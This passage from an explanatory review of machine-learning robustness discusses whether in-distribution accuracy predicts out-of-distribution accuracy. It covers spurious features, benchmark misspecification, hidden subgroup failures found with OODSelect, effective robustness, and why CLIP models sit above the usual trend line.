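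The simulated shift is a weak point, however, because Sanyal and colleagues set its direction after training, moving nearly every nuisance feature against the sign of its learned weight. Under the Gaussian theory, a shift aimed at one model in this way can already be expected to break the line. In the example above, if the 100 features moved by the same amount in random directions, the typical change in score would be only 0.125, a tenth as large. Sanyal and colleagues argue that slight misalignment is enough. But when they varied the angle between the shift and the worst possible direction, the inverse trend appeared below 45 degrees, and the correlation became more positive as the angle approached 90. In 300 dimensions, a random direction is almost always within a few degrees of 90, outside the range where the inverse trend appeared.

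Real data are needed to show that unplanned shifts can line up with memorised features. One test used handwritten digits coloured so that colour partly predicted the label. Some of the labels were flipped, and networks of various widths were trained until they made no training errors. OOD accuracy was measured on new digits with a weaker link between colour and label. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were.

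The other test used about 400 pretrained networks, fine-tuned on satellite images of five types of site. In 90% of the training images, the type of site matched a particular region of the world. The OOD test set was the benchmark's standard set of later images.

| Labels | Fit to the training data | Region linked to label | ID–OOD correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Yes | Positive |
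| Noisy | Perfect | Yes | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example after early stopping | Yes | Positive, but weaker |
| Noisy | – | No | Almost zero |

On these images, the negative correlation appeared only when noisy labels, a perfect fit and a spurious feature were combined. Stopping training early or penalizing large weights prevents a perfect fit, so it should also prevent the negative correlation. Sanyal and colleagues corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5, and few real datasets are that noisy. Miller and colleagues found one of their tightest lines, with an R² of 0.984, on images from the same source with the original labels and no artificial link to region.

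### Trends that bend

Some shifts change only the proportions of groups that were already in the training data. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of six such datasets. In a typical case, the training data contained 90% of a majority group and 10% of a minority group, while the OOD test contained equal shares. The two accuracies are then

ID = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy,

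OOD = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy.

Liang and colleagues plotted models' minority accuracy against their majority accuracy and found a curve, which they call a moon shape. The curve was most pronounced in the three datasets with a spurious feature, such as one in which most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. It was subtler in the three where the minority was just rare. In controlled experiments, strengthening the spurious correlation bent the curve more. The shape persisted across architectures, hyperparameters and training lengths, with or without pretraining.

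The curve is not mathematically necessary. Given any two models, an engineer could toss a biased coin to choose which one classifies each photo. Varying the bias would produce every combination of accuracies on the straight line between the two, but ordinary training doesn't yield them.

In some regions of the curve, minority accuracy falls steadily as majority accuracy rises. Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data. If majority accuracy rises from 90% to 94% while minority accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, ID accuracy rises from 87% to 89.6% and OOD accuracy falls from 75% to 72%. A team that looked only at ID accuracy would think the new model was better.

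Liang and colleagues see their work as extending accuracy-on-the-line because the relationship is still precise. A rising curve satisfies Miller and colleagues' correlation property as well as a line does. Although a curve that turns downward violates that property, it still leaves little room for underspecification in overall accuracy if models lie close to it. However, they lie close to the curve partly because both scores are averages of the same two numbers.

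### Tables of records

In tabular data, the link between the inputs and the label often changes. For example, the same job and education may predict a high income in one state but not in another. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* nevertheless reports a correlation of 0.81 between ID and OOD accuracy across all its models and tasks. Accuracy dropped more on tasks where the label proportions had changed more (a correlation of 0.71).

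A correlation of 0.81 corresponds to an R² of about 0.66, well below the values for re-created photo benchmarks. The correlation also pools different tasks. Some tasks are easy on both distributions and others are hard on both, which would produce a positive correlation even if ID accuracy did not help choose between models for any single task.

Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) show in *Data Curation Matters* how a high R² can be misleading. They trained 934 model configurations on census records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on four other states and Puerto Rico. They trained the same configurations again after a language model had converted each record into a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Many of the models trained on embeddings gave the same answer for everyone.

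If a model collapses to giving everyone the same answer, its accuracy equals the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all the models that collapse to the same answer land on the same point of the plot. In one comparison between California and Puerto Rico, about 62% of the configurations did so. R² was much higher than for the models trained on the original tables, although the remaining models showed no linear trend.

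Suppose 60 of 100 models share the same point on the plot and the other 40 form a cloud with no correlation, centred four of the cloud's standard deviations away on each axis. R² is zero within the cloud but 0.82 for all 100 models. The problem was harder to notice in the Puerto Rico data because one income class is much more common there, so models that ignored their input were among the most accurate. Plotting macro F1 scores instead of accuracy removed only part of the false trend. Mattioli and colleagues also found a case where a genuine linear trend on the original tables disappeared when they used embeddings, so a trend found with one representation of the data may not hold for another.

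### Telling the failures apart

| Pattern | Examples | Does ID accuracy predict OOD accuracy? | Bearing on underspecification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical smear or shapeless cloud | Camelyon17 across models and pretraining seeds; PACS sketches to photos | Hardly | Supports it, unless a repetitive or overly easy test is to blame |
| Flat line | Infographics to doodles | No, since every model fails | Neither for nor against |
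| Tight curve | Majority and minority groups | Yes, but not linearly | Against it, for overall accuracy |
| Falling line | Preprint abstracts over time; satellite images with memorised label noise | Yes, in the wrong direction | A different failure |

When the points form a vertical smear, ranking models by ID accuracy doesn't help, but it does no harm. When the line falls, the same ranking reliably picks a model with poor OOD accuracy. ID accuracy is still informative in that case, and an engineer who knew the direction of the trend could stop training earlier or accept a lower ID score. A falling line therefore resembles the structural failure in the surgical ink example.

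Camelyon17 shows both failures. Its networks differ widely in OOD accuracy at similar ID accuracy, and training each network for longer raises its ID accuracy but lowers its OOD accuracy. Whether the second effect counts as underspecification depends on ε, the margin within which D'Amour and colleagues count models as equally good. If a two-point difference in ID accuracy matters to the hospital, then optimizing the training objective makes the model worse OOD. If it doesn't, all the versions belong to the near-optimal set F*, and the number of training passes is one more arbitrary choice that changes how the model behaves in a new hospital.

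## Do the benchmarks make the trend look more general than it is?

A linear trend on a benchmark is evidence only about the kinds of shift in that benchmark. Most results so far come from a few public collections, which researchers often built from existing data, such as slides from another hospital or pictures in another style. If these collections rarely include shifts where relying on spurious features lowers a model's accuracy, positive linear trends will be more common in papers than in practice.

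### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Domain generalization is the study of how to train models for distributions that are absent from their training data. Researchers usually divide a dataset into domains, such as the four picture styles in PACS, then train on some domains and test on another. Specialised algorithms compare the training domains to find features whose link to the label varies between them. If foliage appears with birds more often in the photos than in the paintings, the trained model should rely less on foliage.

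Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, tested whether domain generalization algorithms help. Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing the final model, so nobody could compare their scores fairly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing the final model. Carefully tuned empirical risk minimization (ERM), which ignores the differences between domains, matched the state of the art on all the datasets.

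Accuracy-on-the-line predicts that domain generalization algorithms will struggle to beat ERM. If OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy, an algorithm can do little better than raise ID accuracy, which ERM already does. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute ERM's strong results to the benchmarks instead. They argue that spurious features remain useful in most of the test domains, so an algorithm that discards them loses information and gains nothing. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that pretrained weights and careless model selection can both leak information about the test domain.

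The benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because one of DomainBed's datasets is Colored MNIST. Its makers coloured handwritten digits so that colour predicts the label, then reversed the relationship in one domain. An algorithm that ignored colour would do better on the reversed digits, but a model that uses colour scores higher on held-out data from the other two domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that an algorithm without a model selection strategy is incomplete, and here the strategy matters as much as the algorithm.

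### What a benchmark has to shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call a benchmark misspecified if researchers use it to test robustness to spurious features but its shift doesn't make those features harmful. To put the idea in symbols, let f_all be a classifier that uses every helpful feature in the training data, and f_stable one that uses only the features whose link to the label survives the shift. Spurious features are tempting because

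ID accuracy of f_all > ID accuracy of f_stable.

A well-specified benchmark reverses the inequality:

OOD accuracy of f_all < OOD accuracy of f_stable.

An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives two ways for this to happen. Either the spurious feature's link to the label reverses, or its signal becomes weak enough relative to its noise. The group also shows that ID and OOD accuracy don't have a strong positive correlation on benchmarks with such a reversal.

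The earlier example of a bird's shape and its background shows how weak the signal has to become. In the training data, each feature has a mean of 1 and a noise variance of 1. The table compares a classifier that weights both features equally with one that uses only shape, for different values of the background's mean after the shift.

| Background's mean after the shift | Shape and background | Shape only |
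|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 92% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 89% | 84% |
| 0.41 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 76% | 84% |
| −1 (full reversal) | 50% | 84% |

The background can lose more than half of its signal before the classifier would do better without it. If the mean stays at 1 and only the noise grows, the variance has to rise above 3 before that happens. Classifiers that use the background to varying degrees could therefore show a rising trend even though the shift has made this spurious feature less predictive.

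This condition concerns the slope of the trend, but underspecification concerns the spread around it, which a smaller shift is enough to reveal. A classifier that uses only the background has the same 84% ID accuracy as one that uses only the shape. If the background's mean falls to 0.7, the background classifier's accuracy drops to 76%, eight points below the shape classifier's. As in the Gaussian theory, little scatter can mean either that the shift hardly affected the features on which the models differ or that the models are alike. The line would be evidence against underspecification only if the models were alike.

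### The audit

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy-on-the-line, so the team judged them misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) reports that the team also examined CivilComments, a collection of online comments, and found that spurious correlations are a concern in text as well.

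They judged only a few datasets well specified. Colored MNIST has the kind of reversal that such a dataset needs, but it is artificial. For real data, they recommended looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can abruptly change which patients a hospital sees and how it treats them. These changes can alter which incidental features go with which diagnosis.

The team also advises against averaging results across datasets. In a suite of seven, a method that helps on the one dataset with a harmful shift can look mediocre on average if it slightly lowers accuracy on the other six.

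### Is the argument circular?

If a benchmark is disqualified whenever out-of-distribution accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy, no benchmark could show that spurious features are harmless. Any new shift that followed this trend would count as another misspecified benchmark.

Part of the argument survives this objection. If harmful shifts destroy the rising line, then a rising line shows that the shift wasn't harmful in that way, which limits what a benchmark result can tell us about other shifts. But this doesn't show that harmful shifts are common, and calling a benchmark "misspecified" suggests that it should have contained one. The team needs to support that claim with a reason that doesn't depend on the line.

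Their reason comes from a medical example that Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, described to Stanford HAI. A 2019 study examined a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Many patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis, and the model learned to rely on the tube. Such a model would be most likely to miss undiagnosed patients, who need it most. We can see this danger from how hospitals treat patients, without plotting any models' accuracy. The example shows that harmful shifts occur, but not how often.

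Researchers can also measure a dataset's shift directly. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes diversity shift, in which new kinds of input appear, from correlation shift, in which features go with different labels than before. It says that datasets dominated by diversity shift had been studied extensively, while spurious correlations had drawn attention only recently, which supports the claim that the standard collections are lopsided. But not everyone would correct the imbalance in the same way. *NICO++* (2023), another benchmark paper, argues that a good test changes the inputs a lot but the relationship between inputs and labels only a little.

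A third kind of evidence comes from retraining models without the suspect features. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compared models that used only features with a causal influence on the outcome to models that used all available features, on 16 tabular tasks in areas such as health, employment and education. The models that used all features consistently did better in new domains. This test isn't circular, because it could have gone the other way, and its result suggests that the non-causal features were harmless on these tasks.

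Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the datasets where the causal models had done worst. They found that the relationship to the outcome had changed most for many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income data, and had hardly changed for many non-causal features. They suggest that the classification was wrong or that unmeasured factors influenced the outcomes.

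They also ran a simulation. As in the bird example, the model that used all the features did better than the purely causal model while the non-causal features kept their link to the outcome, and worse once that link reversed. A non-causal feature can therefore be stable across all the domains in a study and still fail in one the study didn't include.

The benchmarks show that spurious features rarely hurt average accuracy on the shifts people have collected, but there is disagreement about how well those shifts represent the ones models will encounter. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks that don't show accuracy-on-the-line, which makes sense for comparing methods that are supposed to ignore spurious features. But using only those benchmarks to estimate how often the trend holds would make it look rarer than it is.

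### How an average can hide a falling trend

A benchmark with a rising line may still contain a harmful shift that affects only some of its examples. The next table gives an invented example of three diagnostic models at a new hospital with two groups of patients.

| | Share of patients | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | – | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| OOD accuracy, group 1 | 60% | 80% | 78% | 76% |
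| OOD accuracy, group 2 | 40% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| OOD accuracy, all patients | 100% | 68.0% | 72.8% | 77.6% |

Overall accuracy rises by 4.8 points from each model to the next, although it falls for most patients. At each step, accuracy rises 15 points in group 2 and falls two points in group 1, and 0.4 × 15 − 0.6 × 2 = 4.8. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy in group 1 is −1, the strongest possible, yet the total loss there is only four points, because a correlation measures how consistently one score falls as the other rises, not how far it falls. The hospital might reasonably install model C anyway, but it should know that C is less accurate than A for group 1.

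### Searching for the hidden group

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced OODSelect, a method for finding such groups without knowing in advance what defines them. They first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ID data. They then record whether each model i is right (1) or wrong (0) on each OOD example j in a table Z, with one row per model and one column per example.

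They then fix a subset size S and search for the S examples that

minimize correlation( Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy), Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy on the subset) ).

The correlation is Pearson's, which ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the R² of a fitted line. A model's accuracy on the subset is the average of its entries in the selected columns. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the search gives every example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty of λ(S − sum of the weights)² for missing the target size S.

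A search like this could easily exploit quirks of particular models, so the team uses 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose among versions of the search and the last 20% to measure the correlation. The examples stay the same throughout. If the correlation is still negative for the last group of models, new models of the same kinds probably fail on those examples too, but this doesn't show whether they would fail on new patients.

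The team counts a correlation of −0.3 or below as an inverse trend. The table gives the largest subset with an inverse trend found in each dataset. The last column is for a subset of the same size, made up of the examples that the models most often got wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Largest subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest examples |
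|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 55,000 of 71,433 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 710 | 25,000 of 52,823 | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 of 146,722 | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS (everyday photos) | 4,200 | 800 of 2,656 | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 of 129,838 | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
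| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 2,980 | 1,500 of 6,122 | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| PACS, sketches | 2,804 | 250 of 3,929 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The subset covers about three quarters of the X-rays, half of the comments, a quarter of the camera-trap photos and 6% of the sketches. Smaller subsets often had much stronger inverse trends. For 30,000 of the X-rays, the correlation was −0.99.

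Random subsets of the same sizes still had correlations between 0.79 and 0.99, so a smaller sample alone doesn't produce an inverse trend. It is harder to rule out that the inverse trend comes from selecting difficult examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write that the correlation for the hardest examples is near zero, as it must be if every model gets them all wrong. But for some subset sizes it reached −0.44 on the X-rays and −0.51 on the Camelyon17 slides. On VLCS and Terra Incognita, the hardest examples produced an inverse trend almost as strong as the selected ones did at the sizes in the table, and the differences are within the margin of error. The large selected subsets of X-rays and comments are much more convincing, because the hardest examples at those sizes had strongly positive correlations.

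A few extreme models can distort Pearson's correlation much more than Spearman's. On PACS and the slides from hospital 5, Spearman's correlation was positive, so models with higher ID accuracy tended to do better even on the selected examples. The team says its conclusions hold under either measure, but they hold for the X-rays and the comments and not for these two subsets. It also warns that a subset as small as PACS's may be uninformative.

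In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Ghassemi, the senior author, told Jarvis that the best model on average could be "the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Correlations of −0.30 and −0.46 don't establish that, because the best ID model could easily still rank in the middle on the subset.

### Are the selected groups real?

The main objection to OODSelect is that selecting examples can by itself produce the pattern the method searches for. Suppose two models classify 100 photos. Both are right on 60 and both wrong on 10, the better model alone is right on 20, and the weaker one alone on 10. The better model therefore gets 80 right and the weaker one 70. If we drop 11 of the photos that only the better model got right, it gets 69 of the remaining 89 right and the weaker one gets 70. We have reversed the ranking on 89% of the data without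 learning anything about birds or backgrounds.

With thousands of models, the search can succeed only if there are examples that models with low ID accuracy tend to get right and models with high ID accuracy tend to get wrong. If the models were perfectly ordered in Mania and Sra's sense, no such examples would exist. OODSelect therefore shows that the ordering fails for many examples, and that it fails in a similar way for models the search never used. When the team selected the subset with some families of architecture and tested it on others, such as ResNets and vision transformers, the inverse trend on the X-rays weakened but didn't disappear.

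The pattern can also arise without a spurious feature. A poor model that calls every comment harmless is right about all the harmless ones. A better model catches most of the toxic comments but raises a few false alarms, so it scores lower on the harmless comments alone. For the X-rays, the team checked for a similar imbalance between classes and found almost none, because 39% of the selected patients had no abnormal finding, compared with 38% overall.

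Vision-language models that had no training on the ID data for these tasks showed strongly positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This is consistent with the idea that the other models had learned something specific to the ID data that misled them on those examples. The team cautions against treating the result as evidence of robustness, since both sets of images may be new to the vision-language models, or both may have been in their training data.

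A subset would matter in practice if it had a description that someone could use elsewhere. The X-rays are the best example. According to Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 68% of the selected patients had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", which concerns the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all the patients. If both figures count every patient, the share among the patients not selected was about 38%. The selected patients also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. The team reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the central part of the chest. Another hospital could check this by testing models on those patients separately, without running OODSelect.

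The evidence from other datasets is thinner. In Terra Incognita, the selected photos included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out looked more like the training photos, with bobcats centred and in daylight. When the team asked language and vision models to describe how the subsets differed, the answers included "extreme weather conditions" for PACS, even though the OOD images there are sketches. The team concedes that this approach gave inconsistent results. Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, but this is expected because the same search was run on the same table of right and wrong answers.

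Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also answer a more basic objection, that a correlation shouldn't count as spurious if it still helps on average after the shift. They point to associations between occupation and gender, which are so widespread that they appear in both the training data and any naturally collected test set. A model that relies on them can score well on both and still fail people who don't fit the pattern. In the published paper, they softened an earlier version's claim that the positive trend "is often" an artifact of aggregation to "can be", which fits their results better.

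## What does effective robustness measure, and what moves a model off the line?

Where the linear trend holds, researchers can use it as a baseline. A training method that raises OOD accuracy may have made the model more robust, or only more accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes these cases by measuring how far a model sits above the line.

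### Height above the line

Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the baseline line predicts for a model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f).

Taori and colleagues give the example of two models, one scoring 80% ID and 75% OOD and the other 90% and 76%. They would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points under the shift, while the second loses 14, even though the second scores a point higher on the shifted data.

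Because a model can have a high ρ and still be poor, they add a measure called relative robustness. It compares a model f′, trained with some robustness intervention, to the same model f without it:

τ(f′) = OOD accuracy of f′ − OOD accuracy of f.

A useful intervention should make both ρ and τ positive.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, fitted a line to the ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracies of 50 networks and got a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 on the probit scale. A model with 80% ID accuracy has a probit score of 0.842, so the line predicts an OOD score of 0.946 × 0.842 − 0.309 = 0.487, or 68.7% accuracy. If the model reaches 72%, its effective robustness is 3.3 percentage points.

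The same distance from the line in probit units would give a more accurate model a smaller ρ. At an expected accuracy of 95%, for example, ρ would be only 0.9 points.

The measure also works only if models fall close to the line. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, Baek and colleagues' fitted line has an R² of only 0.26. It predicts about 75% OOD accuracy for a model with 95% ID accuracy, but Miller and colleagues found models at that ID accuracy with OOD accuracies anywhere from 50% to 95%. So ρ would range from about −25 to +20 points without any intervention. On ImageNet-A, the baseline bends sharply because the dataset's makers kept only photos that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted that baseline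 in two pieces.

### How guessing raises the score

Suppose the 80% model lies exactly on the line, with an OOD accuracy of 68.7%, and half of its answers are replaced with random guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The guesses are almost never right, so its ID accuracy falls to about 40% and its OOD accuracy to about 34%. The line predicts an OOD accuracy of only 29% for a model with 40% ID accuracy, so the damaged model has an effective robustness of about 5 points, more than the model that reached 72%. Its relative robustness is −34 points.

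Replacing some of a CIFAR-10 classifier's predictions with random guesses moves it off the line. Miller and colleagues explain this geometrically. As the share of guesses grows, the model moves along a straight line in raw percentages, towards the point where both accuracies equal chance. The baseline is straight only on the probit scale and curves below that path in raw percentages, so the diluted model ends up above the baseline. The model gains effective robustness (ρ) because random guesses are equally accurate on old and new photos, even though the guesses use no information about the photos.

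A positive ρ therefore shows that a model departs from the trend, but not that it has learned better features or is worth using. The example also suggests checking any reported gain by testing whether mixing guesses into an ordinary model's predictions would produce the same ρ at the same ID accuracy.

### Interventions on natural shifts

Taori and colleagues measured the effective robustness of 204 ImageNet models. Of these, 78 were standard models, 86 used an explicit robustness intervention such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. They distinguished synthetic shifts, which alter existing images, from natural shifts, which use unmodified images.

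Many interventions worked on the synthetic shifts they were designed for but gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

Adversarially trained models had high ρ but negative τ on two video datasets. The test takes a short run of nearly identical frames and scores the model on the frame it handles worst. The models' average ρ was 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on the other, but their average τ, computed for ResNet-50s, was −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training made predictions more consistent from frame to frame, but it lowered accuracy so much that an ordinary ResNet-50 still did better on the worst frame.

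The interventions did better on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions. A combination of two augmentation methods had a ρ of 11.2 points, and one adversarially trained model had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7 points. So the negative result applies to particular natural shifts, and methods other than changing the training data sometimes help.

Extra training data was the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. A network trained on 11,000 classes of ImageNet photos had a ρ of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had a ρ of 1.5. One network trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, had a ρ of 1.1, but another had −0.23, so the amount of data alone can't explain these differences. Cutting ImageNet's training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size also lowered accuracy without changing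 ρ, which fits the earlier finding that more data of the same kind moves a model along the line.

### Models that never trained on the task

The first models with large effective robustness across many natural shifts were versions of CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions collected from the web. CLIP can classify photos without any training on the task (zero-shot classification) by comparing each photo with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picking the class whose caption fits best. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) note in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that CLIP loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, where most ImageNet models lose about 12.

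A model can classify images zero-shot without having trained on captions. Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet networks directly to CIFAR-10 photos, letting them choose only among the matching classes. These networks fell on a separate line, closer to the diagonal than the ordinary one. That makes sense if part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from training on CIFAR-10, which teaches a model patterns that work better on the old photos than on the new ones. But the ImageNet networks had trained on neither set and still did somewhat worse on the new photos, so the new photos also seem to be harder for current models. Two CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary CIFAR-10 line, below the ImageNet networks.

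Results were less consistent when Miller and colleagues pretrained networks on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on the task. The fine-tuned networks had higher accuracy on both distributions, but on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images of FMoW they stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam's camera-trap images they followed the separate line mentioned earlier, and the weight decay used in fine-tuning also affected where they fell on the plot. The researchers suggest that the many viewpoints in ImageNet could help a classifier cope with a new camera's angle, but would help little with satellite images, which are always taken from straight above. They did not test this explanation directly.

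### What fine-tuning takes away

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) measured ρ after every pass through the fine-tuning data. For networks pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet, ρ rose, peaked and then fell. By the end it had vanished on ImageNet-V2, though some remained on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Networks that started from random weights had no significant ρ at any point, so partial training alone doesn't lift a model above the line.

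The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining data. Fine-tuning on the hardest CIFAR-10 photos also raised the peak but lowered final accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues tested whether networks lose effective robustness because they forget what they learned in pretraining. They mixed ImageNet photos back in while fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-10. The network kept 63% accuracy on ImageNet instead of dropping to 39%, but it retained no more effective robustness. None of the other remedies they tried worked either.

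Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, had more success by averaging weights. If θ₀ holds the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ those of the fine-tuned model, their method, WiSE-FT, uses

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁,

usually with α = 0.5. The table gives their results for a large CLIP model. Its columns for expected accuracy and ρ apply the ImageNet-V2 line from the worked example, and the last column averages accuracy on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A.

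| Version of CLIP | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Expected on ImageNet-V2 | ρ on ImageNet-V2 (points) | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 64.7% | 5.8 | 73.4% |
| Only the last layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 75.2% | 0.6 | 72.6% |
| All layers fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 76.5% | 0.3 | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 77.3% | 2.2 | 76.9% |

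Fine-tuning all layers almost eliminates ρ on ImageNet-V2 but raises accuracy there by 6.3 points. The fine-tuned model is therefore the better choice for anyone who cares only about photos like those in ImageNet-V2, despite its lower effective robustness. On the other shifts, accuracy falls. It drops from 89.0% to 79.8% on ImageNet-R, and the average over all five shifts drops by almost five points. WiSE-FT beats the fully fine-tuned model on all five shifts and on ImageNet.

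Averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starts normally gives a useless network, but θ₁ was fine-tuned from θ₀, and accuracy stays high all along the straight path between them. The two models also make mistakes on different photos. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted data and the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, so the averaged model tended to follow whichever was more accurate on that data.

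CLIP isn't the best starting point for every task, though. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, fine-tuned models on few labelled images, as few as 1,370 for iWildCam. On iWildCam and Camelyon17, a transformer of the same size pretrained on ImageNet without labels did better than CLIP both ID and OOD. Interventions that worked with plentiful data often failed to make both ρ and τ positive when labels were scarce. Combining CLIP with WiSE-FT was the most reliable exception.

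### Why CLIP leaves the line

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in at least five ways. It trains on far more images and a different mix of them, learns from captions instead of labels, uses a contrastive loss (which pulls matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart), and classifies using written prompts. Fang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of each difference.

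"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tests whether captions explain CLIP's robustness. It recovers the original Flickr text for 463,622 of ImageNet's training photos, then compares CLIP-style models trained on the photos and text with ordinary classifiers trained on the same photos and their labels. Both kinds of model follow roughly the same trend, far below the original CLIP.

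The reverse experiment used YFCC-15M, about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training does give effective robustness. The researchers fine-tuned a network that had learned from the images alone, using the 1.7 million images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The experiment used word matching and no language model. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% out of distribution (OOD), compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the captions. The two had similar effective robustness.

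Contrastive training on ImageNet alone gave little or no effective robustness. Rewriting the prompts raised ρ in some of more than a hundred trials, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses produced the same rise. Taori and colleagues had already used subsampling to rule out the number of images as a cause, at least over the range they tried. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly by letting developers use varied, unlabelled web images.

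A training set collected from the web might contain the test images or similar ones. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web images. They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, whereas ImageNet's training set has near-duplicates of 0.04% of them. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no similar image in the training data and up to 69% on those with a duplicate.

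Sketches that are common on the web may also be easy to classify, so the gap between 35% and 69% doesn't prove that close matches in the training data raise accuracy. To test this, the researchers retrained CLIP without the close matches. For each test image, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the most similar photo in ImageNet's training set. The retrained CLIP was only slightly less accurate on the corresponding test sets, so close matches explain little of its performance.

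*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a stricter experiment, which removed a whole style of image. CLIP models trained only on about 57 million natural photos from LAION did significantly worse on renditions, such as drawings and paintings, than models trained on equally large mixed samples. The two findings are compatible, because removing the images most similar to each test sketch still leaves many other sketches in the training data. To do well on sketches, CLIP apparently needs to be trained on drawings, but not on ones that closely match the test images. If so, ImageNet-Sketch is much less out-of-distribution for CLIP than for a classifier trained on ImageNet photos.

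### Which test set counts as in-distribution?

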